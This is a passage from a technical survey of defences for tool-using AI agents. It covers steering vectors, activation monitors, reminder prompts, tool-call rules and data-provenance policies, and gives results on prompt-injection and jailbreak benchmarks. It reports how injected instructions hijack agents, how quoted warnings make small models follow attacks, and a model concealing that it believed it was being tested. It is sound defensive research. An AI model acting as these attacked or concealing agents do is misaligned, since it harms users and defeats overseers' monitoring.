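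Standing guidance for each tool is a gentler option. ToolShield, a defence released with MT-AgentRisk, has an agent try out its tools before deployment, turns what it learns into safety advice for each tool, and keeps that advice in the prompt throughout. It could write the guidance for the invoicing service automatically. When Wang and colleagues tested ToolShield on MT-AgentRisk, it cut attack success from 84 to 55 percent, and 91 percent of benign runs had no refusal. DART did better on all six models, although the measure favours a reminder that asks for a refusal. In *STAC* (2025), which attacks agents through chains of innocent-looking tool calls, ToolShield was the most durable prompt-based defence, but 78.1 percent of the attacks still succeeded against it.

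### When a reminder backfires

DART can also handle prompt injection. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of such attacks, the reminders stopped every attack on Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 30B-A3B. On the 8B models, they sometimes made attacks more successful. The success rate of data-stealing attacks rose from 33 to 87 percent on Qwen3 8B and from 7 to 38 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. The samples are tiny, but the increase from 5 to 13 successful attacks out of 15 on Qwen3 8B is hard to dismiss.

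The monitor had caught these attacks, and Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the quotation in the reminder. A larger model treats the quoted instruction as an example of what not to do, while a small one may treat it as the latest instruction and follow it. A test on MT-AgentRisk is consistent with this explanation. On Qwen3 8B, attacks succeeded 30 percent of the time with a warning that quoted nothing, compared with 40 percent when the warning included the quotation. The warning without a quotation worked worse on three larger models.

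They tried two responses that don't depend on how the model reads a quotation. One replaced the suspicious segment with a note that the software had withheld it. This kept attack success at or below 9 percent in every injection test, including those where the reminder had backfired, but the agents usually finished fewer of their tasks than with a reminder. The other halted the run, which stopped every attack but left at most 24 percent of the flagged tasks complete. In an MT-AgentRisk attack, however, the flagged segment is one of the user's own requests, and withholding it leaves the rest of the attack in place.

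Developers can find out beforehand which kind of model they have by testing reminders against known attacks and checking whether fewer succeed. Text is easy to tailor, but this result means they can't assume a sensible sentence is harmless.

### Steering compared with a reminder

Wang and colleagues also used DART's direction to steer, so theirs is one of the few direct comparisons between steering and text on agents. They took runs from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark with four groups of tools (workspace, banking, Slack and travel), and kept only those in which the agent had carried out the injected action. They rewound each run to just before that action and intervened. An intervention succeeded if the agent no longer took the attacker's action and still pursued the user's task coherently. This is a much better measure than refusal, because an agent that gives up or produces nonsense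 fails.

The steering formula pulls the activation z back toward its usual position along u:

z′ = z − α(z · u − μ)u

Here u has length one and μ is the average reading on clean runs. If μ is 1 and the current reading is 5, then α = 1 brings the reading back to 1, while α = 2 overshoots to −3. They fitted u without examples from the group of tools being tested.

On Qwen3 14B, steering worked best with α = 2 at a layer halfway through the model. It succeeded in 68 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for a one-line reminder. The percentages are consistent with 25 of 37 cases for steering and 11 of 21 for the reminder, so the difference could easily be chance. But the same layer and strength had also come out best in a first trial with six cases, with almost the same success rate, so the best setting wasn't a fluke of the search.

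Steering quickly became less effective away from that setting. With α at 1 or below, it succeeded in at most 16 percent of cases. With α = 2, its success rate averaged 43 percent across the middle layers and 5 percent outside them. The later layers separated injected from clean runs most widely, so a developer who chose a layer by how well it detects attacks would have steered there. But steering in those layers had almost no effect, presumably because the model's action was already determined by then.

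Wang and colleagues therefore object to steering because it adds two settings with no procedure for calibrating them and leaves no trace in the transcript, not because it is weak. Someone investigating a blocked payment can read a reminder in the transcript, but can't see there that software had altered an activation.

The reminder also has a weak record, succeeding in 47 percent of cases on Qwen3 32B and only 20 percent on Qwen3 30B-A3B. Its great advantage is that it seems to barely disrupt the agent's normal behavior. When the one-line reminder was added in 32 harmless situations on Qwen3 14B, the agent still called a tool every time, and it picked the same function in 94 percent of them. For that model at least, developers could leave the reminder on permanently, without a gate.

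### Rules written for one set of tools

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a small language for writing rules that software enforces outside the model. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the office agent calls the payment tool (the trigger) with an amount above the company's limit (the condition), the software could request the user's confirmation (the response).

The DART study, which shares three authors with AgentSpec, also tests AgentSpec on AgentDojo. The rules for each group of tools listed the calls to guard and the recipients that the user's task or the environment had authorised. On the Slack tools, the rules stopped every attack on all six models, which DART did not. But they also blocked a good deal of legitimate work, because the list of authorised recipients came from one model's normal behaviour and didn't fit the others. Task completion on benign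 Slack runs fell to 40 percent on Llama and 10 percent on Mistral.

Wang and colleagues then applied the rules written for each group of tools to the other three groups. The rules caught nothing in ten of the twelve combinations, and 2 and 20 percent in the other two. A rule that guards Slack's "send channel message" function predictably has no effect on "send email", so rules for known tools can't be relied on to protect an agent using an unknown one. A developer who connected an email tool would need to write a new rule for it.

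DART's direction did carry over to new tools. Fitted on three groups of tools and tested on the fourth, it scored 0.85 to 0.96, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues compare this range with the rules' catch rates, but it matches the AUC scores they report elsewhere for the same test. The two measures aren't comparable, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The rules' catch rates were also low on their own tools, between 2 and 40 percent, because the count includes injections that the agent ignored. The contrast between the direction and the rules is therefore real but smaller than these figures suggest. In a separate test that scored whole runs, the average AUC on AgentDojo was only 0.73.

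The direction probably transfers because it detects an instruction where none belongs, which all these attacks contain. When Wang and colleagues replaced the malicious goal with a harmless one and kept the wording around it, the Qwen3 8B monitor still flagged the text 98 percent of the time. It might also flag a legitimate invoice that asks the reader to confirm receipt. The signal is much weaker when the agent decides to do something unsafe without any injected text. On Agent-SafetyBench, which tests for this, the more capable models reached an AUC of 0.65 to 0.71. A monitor like this could help the office agent with a poisoned invoice, but it would probably miss the agent paying a genuine invoice too early.

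Rules written for single calls can also miss risks that only appear across several calls. On MT-AgentRisk, the AgentSpec rules never fired because no individual call broke one.

### Rules about where the data came from

A rule on the payment tool can catch a fraudulent account number if it checks where the number came from. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) built a system for rules of this kind, which steer the agent through its surroundings instead of its activations.

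The system records the user's request and each tool's inputs and outputs in database tables. It treats a pending tool call as a new row and checks the row against a policy before the call runs. In a shopping task, the policy might require that the product in the basket come from the user's order history. If a malicious email persuades the agent to buy diet pills, the software blocks the purchase because the product number, though it looks valid, didn't come from that history. For the office agent, a policy could require that every account number come from the supplier register, even if the invoice shows a different one.

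The software then gives the agent the failed condition, the relevant records and the sources it may use, and asks it to construct the call again. This explanation serves the same purpose as a safe-action reference, but the agent receives it only after a violation. Summers and colleagues tested how much the explanation matters on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, coding and everyday tasks with injected instructions. Attack success was close to zero however the software responded to a violation, but task success varied. Compared with no defence, ending the run at the first violation lowered task success by 36.2 percentage points, a generic error message lowered it by 10.5, and the specific explanation raised it by 6.5.

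With these explanations, the Qwen3 235B agent completed 61 percent of AgentDyn's tasks and no attack succeeded. Nine other defences either let many attacks through or blocked much of the agent's normal work. Across four benchmarks and five models, the average attack success rate fell from 30–74 percent to 0.2–14 percent, depending on the benchmark. These models are much larger than those in most steering studies, and the researchers ran them all through a hosted service, which wouldn't have allowed steering.

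Someone still has to supply the policies. Summers and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write them for each task from the user's request and the tool descriptions. They first corrected the policies for ten tasks by hand and used some of these as examples for the rest. In principle this suits open-ended work, because both inputs are available as soon as the tool is. But they also checked the generated policies by hand, and some were still wrong. On AgentDojo, the policies were so strict that Kimi K2.5 completed fewer tasks than without them. They leave open how to write and manage such policies at scale.

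The policies also rely on a model's judgment. In AgentDyn, the malicious instruction and the information the agent needs are often in the same document, so a policy can't separate them by source alone. Instead, it has a language model check whether the text contains instructions aimed at the agent. The zero percent on AgentDyn depends partly on that model being right. A rule about data sources would also allow an unapproved payment to the correct account, unless the rule required approval too.

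### What laboratories run in production

AI companies still use activations alongside text and rules. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both described monitors in which a probe first checks the activations and a language model then reviews suspicious cases. Anthropic's monitor looks for misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind's looks for cyberattacks. Both are meant to catch people misusing a model, not an agent going wrong by itself.

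OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's own agents. It starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, then an investigating agent and an automated investigation. People respond to the findings. Much as in DART, activations provide a first signal that takes little compute, and a later stage that works in words determines the response.

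Anthropic's reason for investing in activations is an argument against relying on text. Lindsey warned in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. If the office agent decides to pay a dubious invoice without writing anything about it, a monitor that reads only its text can't detect the decision until the agent calls the payment tool. A rule at the payment tool would still work, if someone had written one.

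Some of Anthropic's monitoring turns activations back into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used such descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools of this kind, though Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

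## What it costs to build and maintain controls for many tasks

Developers have to build each steering control, just as they have to write each rule enforced at a payment tool. Building one control takes a modest amount of work, but an office agent with hundreds of tools may need hundreds of controls, and its developers will have to revise them as the tools and the model change.

Building and maintaining a control involves writing examples, labelling them, choosing a layer and strength, testing for side effects, and redoing all of this after a change. Language models can now do much of the example writing, which may look like the most work. Deciding what the agent should have done is harder to automate, and so is testing whether a control has broken something else.

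Running the finished controls takes little storage or computation. Wang and colleagues store ASA's vectors, router and probes for four domains in about 20 KB, so 200 domains would need roughly a megabyte. A LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for the same job, took about 19 MB. The steering itself is a single vector addition. Wang and colleagues' monitor, DART, adds 0.14 to 0.56 seconds to each step it checks, while an ordinary step of Qwen3 8B takes 3.9 seconds. Agent MechSuits takes more computation to run because Luo and colleagues use a search to set the steering strength.

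### What published studies used

| Work | Examples | What one example is |
|---|---|---|
| RealControlBench | 8,100 pairs: 2,700 each for calling a tool, asking for a missing detail and declining | Two responses to the same request |
| ASA | 320 samples over four domains | A request that needs a tool, or one that doesn't |
| *Says Block, Still Acts* | 40 training scenarios per target tool | A task with facts, a policy and candidate tool calls |
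| DART | Harmful and benign runs for each model, plus benign runs to set the alarm threshold | A whole agent run |
| Agent MechSuits | 194 tasks, run on three models | A whole agent run, with safety labels on its steps |

None of these numbers is a measured minimum. Cai and colleagues drew their 8,100 pairs from an existing dataset with 8,804 usable records, so the number probably reflects how many were available more than how many a vector needs. They built other vectors in the same benchmark from 160 mathematics problems, 100 questions, or 64 pairs.

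ASA's 320 samples were used only to build the vectors, and the router and probes needed their own training data. Chen and colleagues used 40 scenarios per tool in their subspace analysis, but 60 in their main steering test. Each kind of rule has 20 variants, so producing 40 scenarios takes less work than it sounds, since they amount to about two rules per tool.

### An illustration with 200 tools

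Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the office agent has 200 tools and its developers build a separate control for each.

| Requirement per tool | Total for 200 tools |
|---|---|
| 2,700 pairs for each of three decisions | 1,620,000 pairs |
| 80 samples (ASA's average per domain) | 16,000 samples |
| 40 scenarios | 8,000 scenarios |
| 40 trials at each of nine strengths | 72,000 runs |

There are also 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs of controls that might interfere with each other.

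At one minute per example, a person would need 27,000 hours, or more than 13 working years, to check 1.62 million pairs, and 133 hours to check the 8,000 scenarios. Whether the project is practical therefore depends almost entirely on how many examples a control needs. The 1.62 million figure is almost certainly too high, because Cai and colleagues' 2,700 pairs covered many tools at once, and they didn't propose collecting that many for each tool.

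### How many examples a vector needs

Direct measurements suggest that the number of pairs needed to compute a steering vector is in the low hundreds. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) compared vectors computed from 15 to 150 pairs with one computed from 500. Adding pairs generally brought the vectors closer to the 500-pair vector, but how quickly this happened varied notably between datasets, so developers can't assume that a number that works for email will work for payments. Braun chose 250 pairs as a default.

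Cosine similarity shows only whether a vector has stabilised. *VSPO* (2026), a paper on using steering vectors during training, measured whether the vector worked by scoring how much expertise the model's answers displayed. The score rose quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and then began to level off. At 150 pairs per tool, the office agent's developers would need 30,000 pairs, about a fiftieth of the worst case above.

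The number of examples needed also depends on the steering method. Yang and colleagues gave each method up to 144 examples per concept and measured how much of its full improvement remained with fewer. The difference in means and HyperSteer kept a relatively large share with only a few examples, whereas A-PSR and FLAS needed more. However, the full improvement from the difference in means was smaller. On Gemma 2 2B, it raised the expression of a concept by 0.31 points on a two-point scale, compared with 1.31 for A-PSR. Training on 500 concepts at once probably also helps HyperSteer work with few examples.

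Developers who add examples to an existing control should also retune its strength. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied the number of examples used to build a steering vector for a vegan persona. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths. Those from larger datasets kept improving as the strength rose, and the text quality didn't collapse until higher strengths.

All these studies steered what a model wrote or which answer it picked. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent curve for an agent's tool calls, where emails may vary less than unsafe payments do.

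### Letting a model write the examples

Producing enough pairs is no longer much of an obstacle. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write 72 pairs for each of 500 concepts, or 36,000 in all. That's more than the office agent would need at 150 per tool.

The quality of the contrasting response pairs is less certain. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They first had an outside language model edit an ordinary response into two versions, one with the behaviour and one without, but this worked poorly for these behaviours. They then had each model write both responses itself, using one system prompt that told it to show the behaviour and another that told it to do the opposite. They built the steering vectors from 128 such pairs per behaviour.

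This worked well for four of the five behaviours. Averaging activations over the whole response and using the best layer and strength brought each of their scores to at least 0.85 out of 1 in every model. The score for the fifth, survival instinct, rose only from 0.39 to 0.45 on Qwen3.5 9B. Reading the activations just before the response began, with the system prompts still in place, raised it to 0.99. The instructions were evidently good enough, but developers of a new control wouldn't know in advance where to read the activations.

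This recipe saves the most work when a model can follow a system prompt asking for the wanted behaviour, but developers could then often leave the instruction in the prompt instead of steering. The recipe helps least when the agent ignores the instruction, because the model then can't reliably produce the good example in each pair.

Automatic checks can filter out bad examples, at least where a right answer exists, but a vector built from the remaining examples can still do harm. To build a vector for shorter reasoning, Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write a detailed solution to a mathematics problem, extract its essential steps and rewrite it concisely. They kept the pair of solutions only if both reached the correct answer, the long one was two to five times the length of the short one, and the short one covered at least 80 percent of the essential steps. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B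 with the mean difference from these pairs, its reasoning became 19 percent shorter, but its accuracy fell from 50.6 to 30.6 percent.

Labeling still requires human work. For Agent MechSuits, Luo and colleagues started with keyword matching, used the patterns it found to prompt Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for draft labels, and then had people review every label. Existing datasets need checking too. Cai and colleagues audited the When2Call test set for correct labels, available tools and sensible follow-ups, and kept 3,109 of 3,652 records. At a similar rate, the office agent's developers would lose about one example in seven.

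### Why a safe action costs more than a refusal

A stock refusal suits almost any harmful request, but a safe-action reference has to fit one situation, including what has already happened in the session.

In a simple case from Cai and colleagues, a search has found two drafts, and the user then asks for a copy of "a file" under a new name. The agent should ask which draft to copy, but nobody could know that without reading the earlier search result. Cai and colleagues also had to repair one of their 600 conversations by hand. The original expected the agent to ask for a missing description that the tool treats as optional, so the corrected version leaves out a required title instead. Only someone who knew the tool's specification would have caught the mistake.

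Payments can go wrong in more ways. If an invoice lacks a signature, the agent should ask the manager. If it duplicates one from last month, the agent should hold it and tell the finance department. If the supplier's bank details have changed, someone should call the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice. A language model could draft all three references, but it would be guessing at the company's rules, and a wrong guess that looked plausible would teach the agent the wrong habit. Someone from finance has to review the drafts, and their time costs more than that of a person checking whether a response counts as a refusal.

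### Finding the layer and strength

The best layer and strength vary between behaviours and models, so developers usually search for them. Hundia and colleagues' full search covers 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 settings per behaviour. With 32 validation prompts, each behaviour requires 3,520 responses, which a judge model scores for the behaviour and for fluency. The fluency score matters because a judge can mistake broken text for hallucination. Running the same search for each of 200 tools would require 704,000 responses.

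They tested a shortcut that uses only the activations already collected for the vector. At each layer, they project the examples onto the line through the two averages, and scale it so that the averages sit at +1 and −1. They then compute

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

where the means and variances are those of the wanted and unwanted examples along the line. Because of the scaling, the numerator is always 2, so d′ depends only on how tightly each group clusters. If both variances are 0.25, d′ is 4. If both are 1, it is 2, and the groups overlap much more.

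Searching only the three layers with the highest d′ reduces the number of settings to test from 110 to 15. For vectors averaged over the response, the three-layer search kept a median of 100 percent of the full search's improvement, and searching a single layer kept 89 percent. The smaller searches did much worse in some cases. For hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, with activations read before the response, the three-layer search scored 0.60, compared with 0.97 for the full search. For vectors read at the final token of the response, searching a single layer kept only 33 percent of the improvement.

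A shortcut of this kind can also fail because the examples are too easy to tell apart. One method that Cai and colleagues tested, ITI, trains a probe on each of Qwen3 8B's 1,152 attention heads and steers the 48 heads whose probes are most accurate. On the instruction-following examples, the probes for between 643 and 745 heads scored 100 percent, depending on the task, so ITI couldn't use accuracy to choose the best 48. The steered model followed 3.2 percent of the instructions, the same as without steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* likewise found that the separation between examples was a poor guide to steering success, though d′ is used for an easier task, ranking layers for a single behaviour.

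Developers also have to set aside examples for the search that they don't use for testing. Cai and colleagues chose their instruction-following settings on the same 200 questions they used to report the results, which makes the steering methods look somewhat better than they are. If developers did the same with a control for payments, they would trust it more than they should.

### Testing for side effects

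Yang and colleagues evaluate steering with 15 metrics that cover areas such as fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Running all 15 on every concept was too much even for a research project, so they ran the less resource-intensive tests on all 500 concepts and the others on only 50.

Skipping these tests would be risky, because side effects generally grew with the strength of the steering. On both models, any activation steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than a prompt also caused more side effects on average. The list doesn't cover tool calls, so the office agent's developers would have to add their own tests, such as whether the payment control also blocks refunds or stops the agent from scheduling a meeting about an invoice.

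Hundia and colleagues tested whether activations could show that steering had worked, so that a judge wouldn't have to read each output. They ran the finished output through the unsteered model and checked which side of the midpoint between the two averages its activations fell on. For multiple-choice answers, this method was nearly perfect on three behaviours and close to chance on the other two. It was unreliable for free text, so developers still need a judge model, a person or a test environment to check what happened.

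The 19,900 possible interactions matter only if two controls can affect the same piece of work. ASA's router picks one domain vector per input, which prevents the most direct conflicts. But an agent's earlier output stays in its context, so a control that changed an email at one turn can influence a payment several turns later. Testing every pair 40 times would take 796,000 runs, so developers would do better to find out which tools their agent uses together and test those combinations.

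### Reusing controls after a change

A steering vector is specific to one model's activations, so a new model normally needs new vectors. Wang and colleagues fit DART's direction separately for each model because the models differ in width and depth. For ASA, the best layer changed from 18 to 21 and the best strength from 4 to 3 between the 1.5-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5.

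Reuse is most promising between versions of the same model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of Qwen 2.5, and between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In most cases, a borrowed vector gave the model a worthwhile part of the gain it got from its own. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) studies transfer between separately fine-tuned copies of one base model, but only for vectors that control sentiment.

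Models trained independently may need different steering vectors, even if they have the same design. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that, among very small models trained from different random starting points, a vector v from one model could push another in the opposite direction. This can happen because the second model can hold the same information in a rotated form. If the rotation is a half turn, the direction (2, 1) in the first model becomes (−2, −1) in the second, so adding the original vector does the reverse of what the developers intended. Developers can correct for this by estimating the rotation R from a batch of activations and steering with Rv instead of v.

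*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a similar conversion from a small model to a larger one in the same family, using a learned map between their activations. This could considerably reduce the work, because a single map would convert all 200 vectors. The developers could build the vectors on a small model and learn one map per upgrade.

None of these studies converted a control for an agent's tool calls, or the gate that determines when that control is applied. After a model upgrade, developers would still have to check each control's strength, gate and side effects. If they replace the model twice a year and repeat the illustrative 72,000 runs each time, they will need 144,000 runs a year.

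Changing a tool can be worse than changing the model, because it can invalidate the examples themselves. Suppose the invoicing service splits its payment function into one call that prepares a payment and another that releases it. The old safe-action references no longer show valid commands, and converting the vector cannot fix that. Wang and colleagues argue for ASA on the grounds that the work of updating prompts and fine-tuned adapters grows in proportion to the number of domains and interface versions. The work ASA requires grows in the same way, though each new domain or version adds less.

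### What would bring the cost down

Automatic generation would make hundreds of controls practical if it came with a reliable check on the agent's actions. Simulated tools can provide that check, as in RealControlBench's multi-turn track, where software compares the resulting files and records with the correct outcome. With a simulated invoicing service, a language model could generate thousands of sessions, and software could sort them by whether the agent sent an unapproved payment. Finance staff would need to specify the company's rules once, instead of reviewing every example. Someone would still have to build the simulation and update it when the real service changes, which is substantial work for each tool.

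The other possibility is that a few tools account for most of the risk. If only ten of the 200 can move money, delete records or send data outside the company, the developers need 1,500 pairs at 150 per tool, 3,600 runs to test nine strengths, and checks on at most 45 pairs of controls. A small team could manage that. They would have to choose the ten by what each tool can lead to over a whole session, because even a tool that only reads email can bring in a message that persuades the agent to pay the wrong account.

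## Whether a calibrated intervention survives a change of context

The office agent's developers will have to repeat the 3,600 runs that set strengths for ten risky tools unless those strengths stay right in new contexts. If they tune a control on short requests, its direction may still push the agent toward restraint late in a long session, while its strength has become too weak or too strong. They could then reuse the direction, but they would have to tune its strength again for every new context.

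### Dose-response curves

To choose a steering strength α, developers try several values and record how much the behaviour changes at each. Plotting the results gives what pharmacologists call a dose-response curve, with α as the dose. They often summarise such a curve by its EC50, the dose that gives half the maximum effect.

Suppose a direction makes a model refuse more often. The table shows the increase in refusal rate, in percentage points, for the model in chat and for two imaginary agents.

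| Strength | Chat | Agent with a shifted curve | Agent with a flatter curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 80 | 80 | 40 |

The maximum effect in chat is 80 points, and strength 4 produces half of that, so the EC50 is 4. A developer who tests only strength 6 sees the effect drop from 80 points in chat to 40 in each agent, and can't tell from that test that the agents need different remedies. The agent with the shifted curve has an EC50 of 6, and raising the strength to 8 restores the full effect. The agent with the flatter curve still has an EC50 of 4, and no strength in the table raises its effect above 40.

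Dividing the agent's effect by the chat effect doesn't help. For the shifted curve, that ratio is 0.25 at strength 4, 0.5 at strength 6 and 1 at strength 8.

### From chat to an agent

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of such shifts. Pinto, an independent researcher, used an automated AI system to run the experiments, which steered six open models toward or away from refusing. Each model received the same 200 instructions twice, once as plain chat and once inside an agent prompt with a set format for reasoning and tool calls. The tools were dummies that returned fixed results.

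The first version of the study, from July 2026, summarised each model by the ratio of steering's effect on it as an agent to the effect in chat, and classed some models as amplifying the steering and others as weakening it. The current version replaces that ratio because full curves showed that it varied with steering strength, ranging from 0.07 to 1.11 on Llama 3.1 8B. In all five cases that Pinto checked, the same model amplified the steering at one strength and weakened it at another.

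The new version compares EC50s instead:

| Model | Steered | EC50 in chat | EC50 as agent | Shift | Agent's EC50 as a share of chat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Toward refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | +1.0 | 121% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Toward refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 | 99% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Away from refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | −5.5 | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Toward refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 | 63% |
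| Gemma 3 12B | Toward refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Away from refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | −10.9 | 36% |

The shift for Qwen 2.5 3B is indistinguishable from zero. Llama needed more steering as an agent, and the other three models needed less. If the office agent ran on Qwen 2.5 7B, a strength tuned in chat to give half the maximum increase in refusals would be 60 percent higher than the agent needed. On Llama, the same procedure would steer the agent too weakly. An error of this size matters most when the range of useful strengths is narrow, as it was for DART's steering.

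The steering direction transferred better than the calibrated strength. Steering still changed refusal in the agent setting, and the fitted curves levelled off at nearly the same height in both settings. On one model, Pinto also recomputed the direction from instructions placed inside the agent prompt, and the agent's curve was still shifted the same way. Collecting new examples in the agent's format therefore doesn't remove the need to test strengths.

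Developers also cannot convert every chat strength into an agent strength with a single factor. In all five cases tested, moving the chat curve sideways matched the agent's curve better than changing its height, but in three of them the curve also changed shape.

The evidence for an upward shift is weak. It comes only from Llama, and the shift's uncertainty interval just reaches zero under a stricter rule about which steering strengths to include. The chat prompt, unlike the agent prompt, also included an instruction encouraging compliance, which may explain some of the shifts. The study measured refusals in small models with short agent prompts, so it can't show how far the curve for an unsafe payment moves after forty tool calls.

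Collapse can also create a false shift. When Pinto steered OLMo 2 toward refusal, the fitted EC50 appeared to rise from 16.7 in chat to 37.1 in the agent. But only 23 percent of the agent's outputs were coherent at strength 30, and 1 percent at strength 43. The few coherent outputs at 43 showed no increase in refusal, so the fitting software placed the midpoint past the peak, where the effect was already falling. Pinto excluded this case. The steered agents in Agent MechSuits collapsed in 13 to 28 percent of outputs, so developers of similar controls need to plot coherence alongside the effect.

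### Predicting the shift

Developers would not need to test every context if they could calculate the shift in advance, but activation size does not reliably predict its direction. Activations were 9 to 14 percent smaller in the agent setting, so the same steering vector was larger relative to them. That would lower the EC50 in every model, but Llama's rose.

Pinto also built a predictor from measurements that don't require generating any text. It perfectly ranked the shifts of the first four models, and then of five. Before testing Gemma 3 12B, the sixth model, Pinto registered a forecast that its shift would be upward and, relative to activation size, the largest of all. The measured shift was strongly downward, and Pinto reports the forecast as refuted.

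The scale of steering strengths also changes with the model. The EC50s in chat range from 4.8 to 2,320, a 479-fold range. Dividing each by the typical size of that model's activations narrows the range to about 22-fold, which gives developers a better starting point, but they still have to search for the right strength. Extra training on the same base model can be enough to make a setting work poorly. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* steered models away from tempting wrong answers in reasoning puzzles. On Llama, the rate of such answers ranged from 69 to 31 percent depending on the strength, but the fixed intervention transferred poorly to a version of Llama trained to reason at length.

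Changing the type of task can change a steering vector's effect even when the model uses no tools. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tuned 36 writing-style vectors on short questions and then used them for emails and summaries. Some styles, such as addressing the reader as "you", became much weaker, while the tweet style became stronger. The study used different judge models and scoring scales in the two settings, so part of the change may come from the scoring.

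### What else the steering changes

A steering strength that produces the right amount of restraint can still damage the model's other behaviour or abilities. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) uses "specificity" to mean the absence of such damage, and divides it into three parts. General specificity means the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means closely related behaviour stays intact. For example, a model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones. Robustness specificity means this related behaviour also survives unfamiliar or adversarial inputs.

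The researchers tested five steering methods on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using that example. Steering with the difference in means raised the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 84 to 92 percent. The model's safety score (1 is best) fell only from 0.97 to 0.93 on plain harmful requests, but from 0.55 to 0.27 on harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. The score on disguised requests fell by 0.05 to 0.30 in all twenty combinations of model and method, even though the researchers had included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of the behavior they wanted.

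Their explanation is that jailbreaks make the model's activations for harmful requests similar to those for harmless ones, so a vector that encourages compliance with harmless requests affects both. The office agent's developers could have the same problem if they steered it to stop asking for confirmation of routine emails. It might still query an obviously suspicious invoice but pay one written to look routine. Testing on ordinary invoices wouldn't reveal the problem.

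Steering vectors for behaviours unrelated to refusal can also weaken it. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for a range of such behaviours on six models. Depending on the vector, the success rate of jailbreaks rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50.

In five of the six models, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation in how vectors affected one type of attack. The overlap is therefore a good warning sign, but removing it typically undid only 15 to 25 percent of the change in attack success. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, and that later layers may partly recreate the removed overlap.

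Overlap between steering directions is a worse guide to side effects in general. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Similarity between directions explained at most 23 percent of the effects. The paper's forecasting method is better than similarity at ranking likely side effects and predicting whether steering will strengthen or weaken each behaviour. Developers could use these forecasts to decide what to test first.

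### Removing the part that weakens refusal

In August 2026, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, presented a more effective repair. Their method, CAST, searches for the harmful part of a vector instead of assuming that it matches the known refusal direction. It learns a direction r of length one and removes the component of the steering vector v along it:

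v* = v − (v · r)r

If v is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the repaired vector is (0, 4). The search selects r to restore refusal of harmful requests without losing the steering's intended effect or increasing refusals of harmless requests. The table gives average attack success over three steered behaviours and seven kinds of test.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, refusal direction removed | Steered, with CAST |
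|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept 88 to 113 percent of the intended effect, depending on the model. The improvement also held for three kinds of attack that weren't used in the search. Refusals of borderline harmless requests were at most 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered level. When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints in a test on Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points.

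These results are strong evidence that much of the damage is avoidable. But the repair adds work for every control, because each vector needs its own search with harmful, harmless and behavioural examples. The tests also covered only chat. For the office agent, developers would want the search to preserve restraint in tool calls, and they might need to measure safety by something other than the refusal words that CAST uses.

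### Several controls at once

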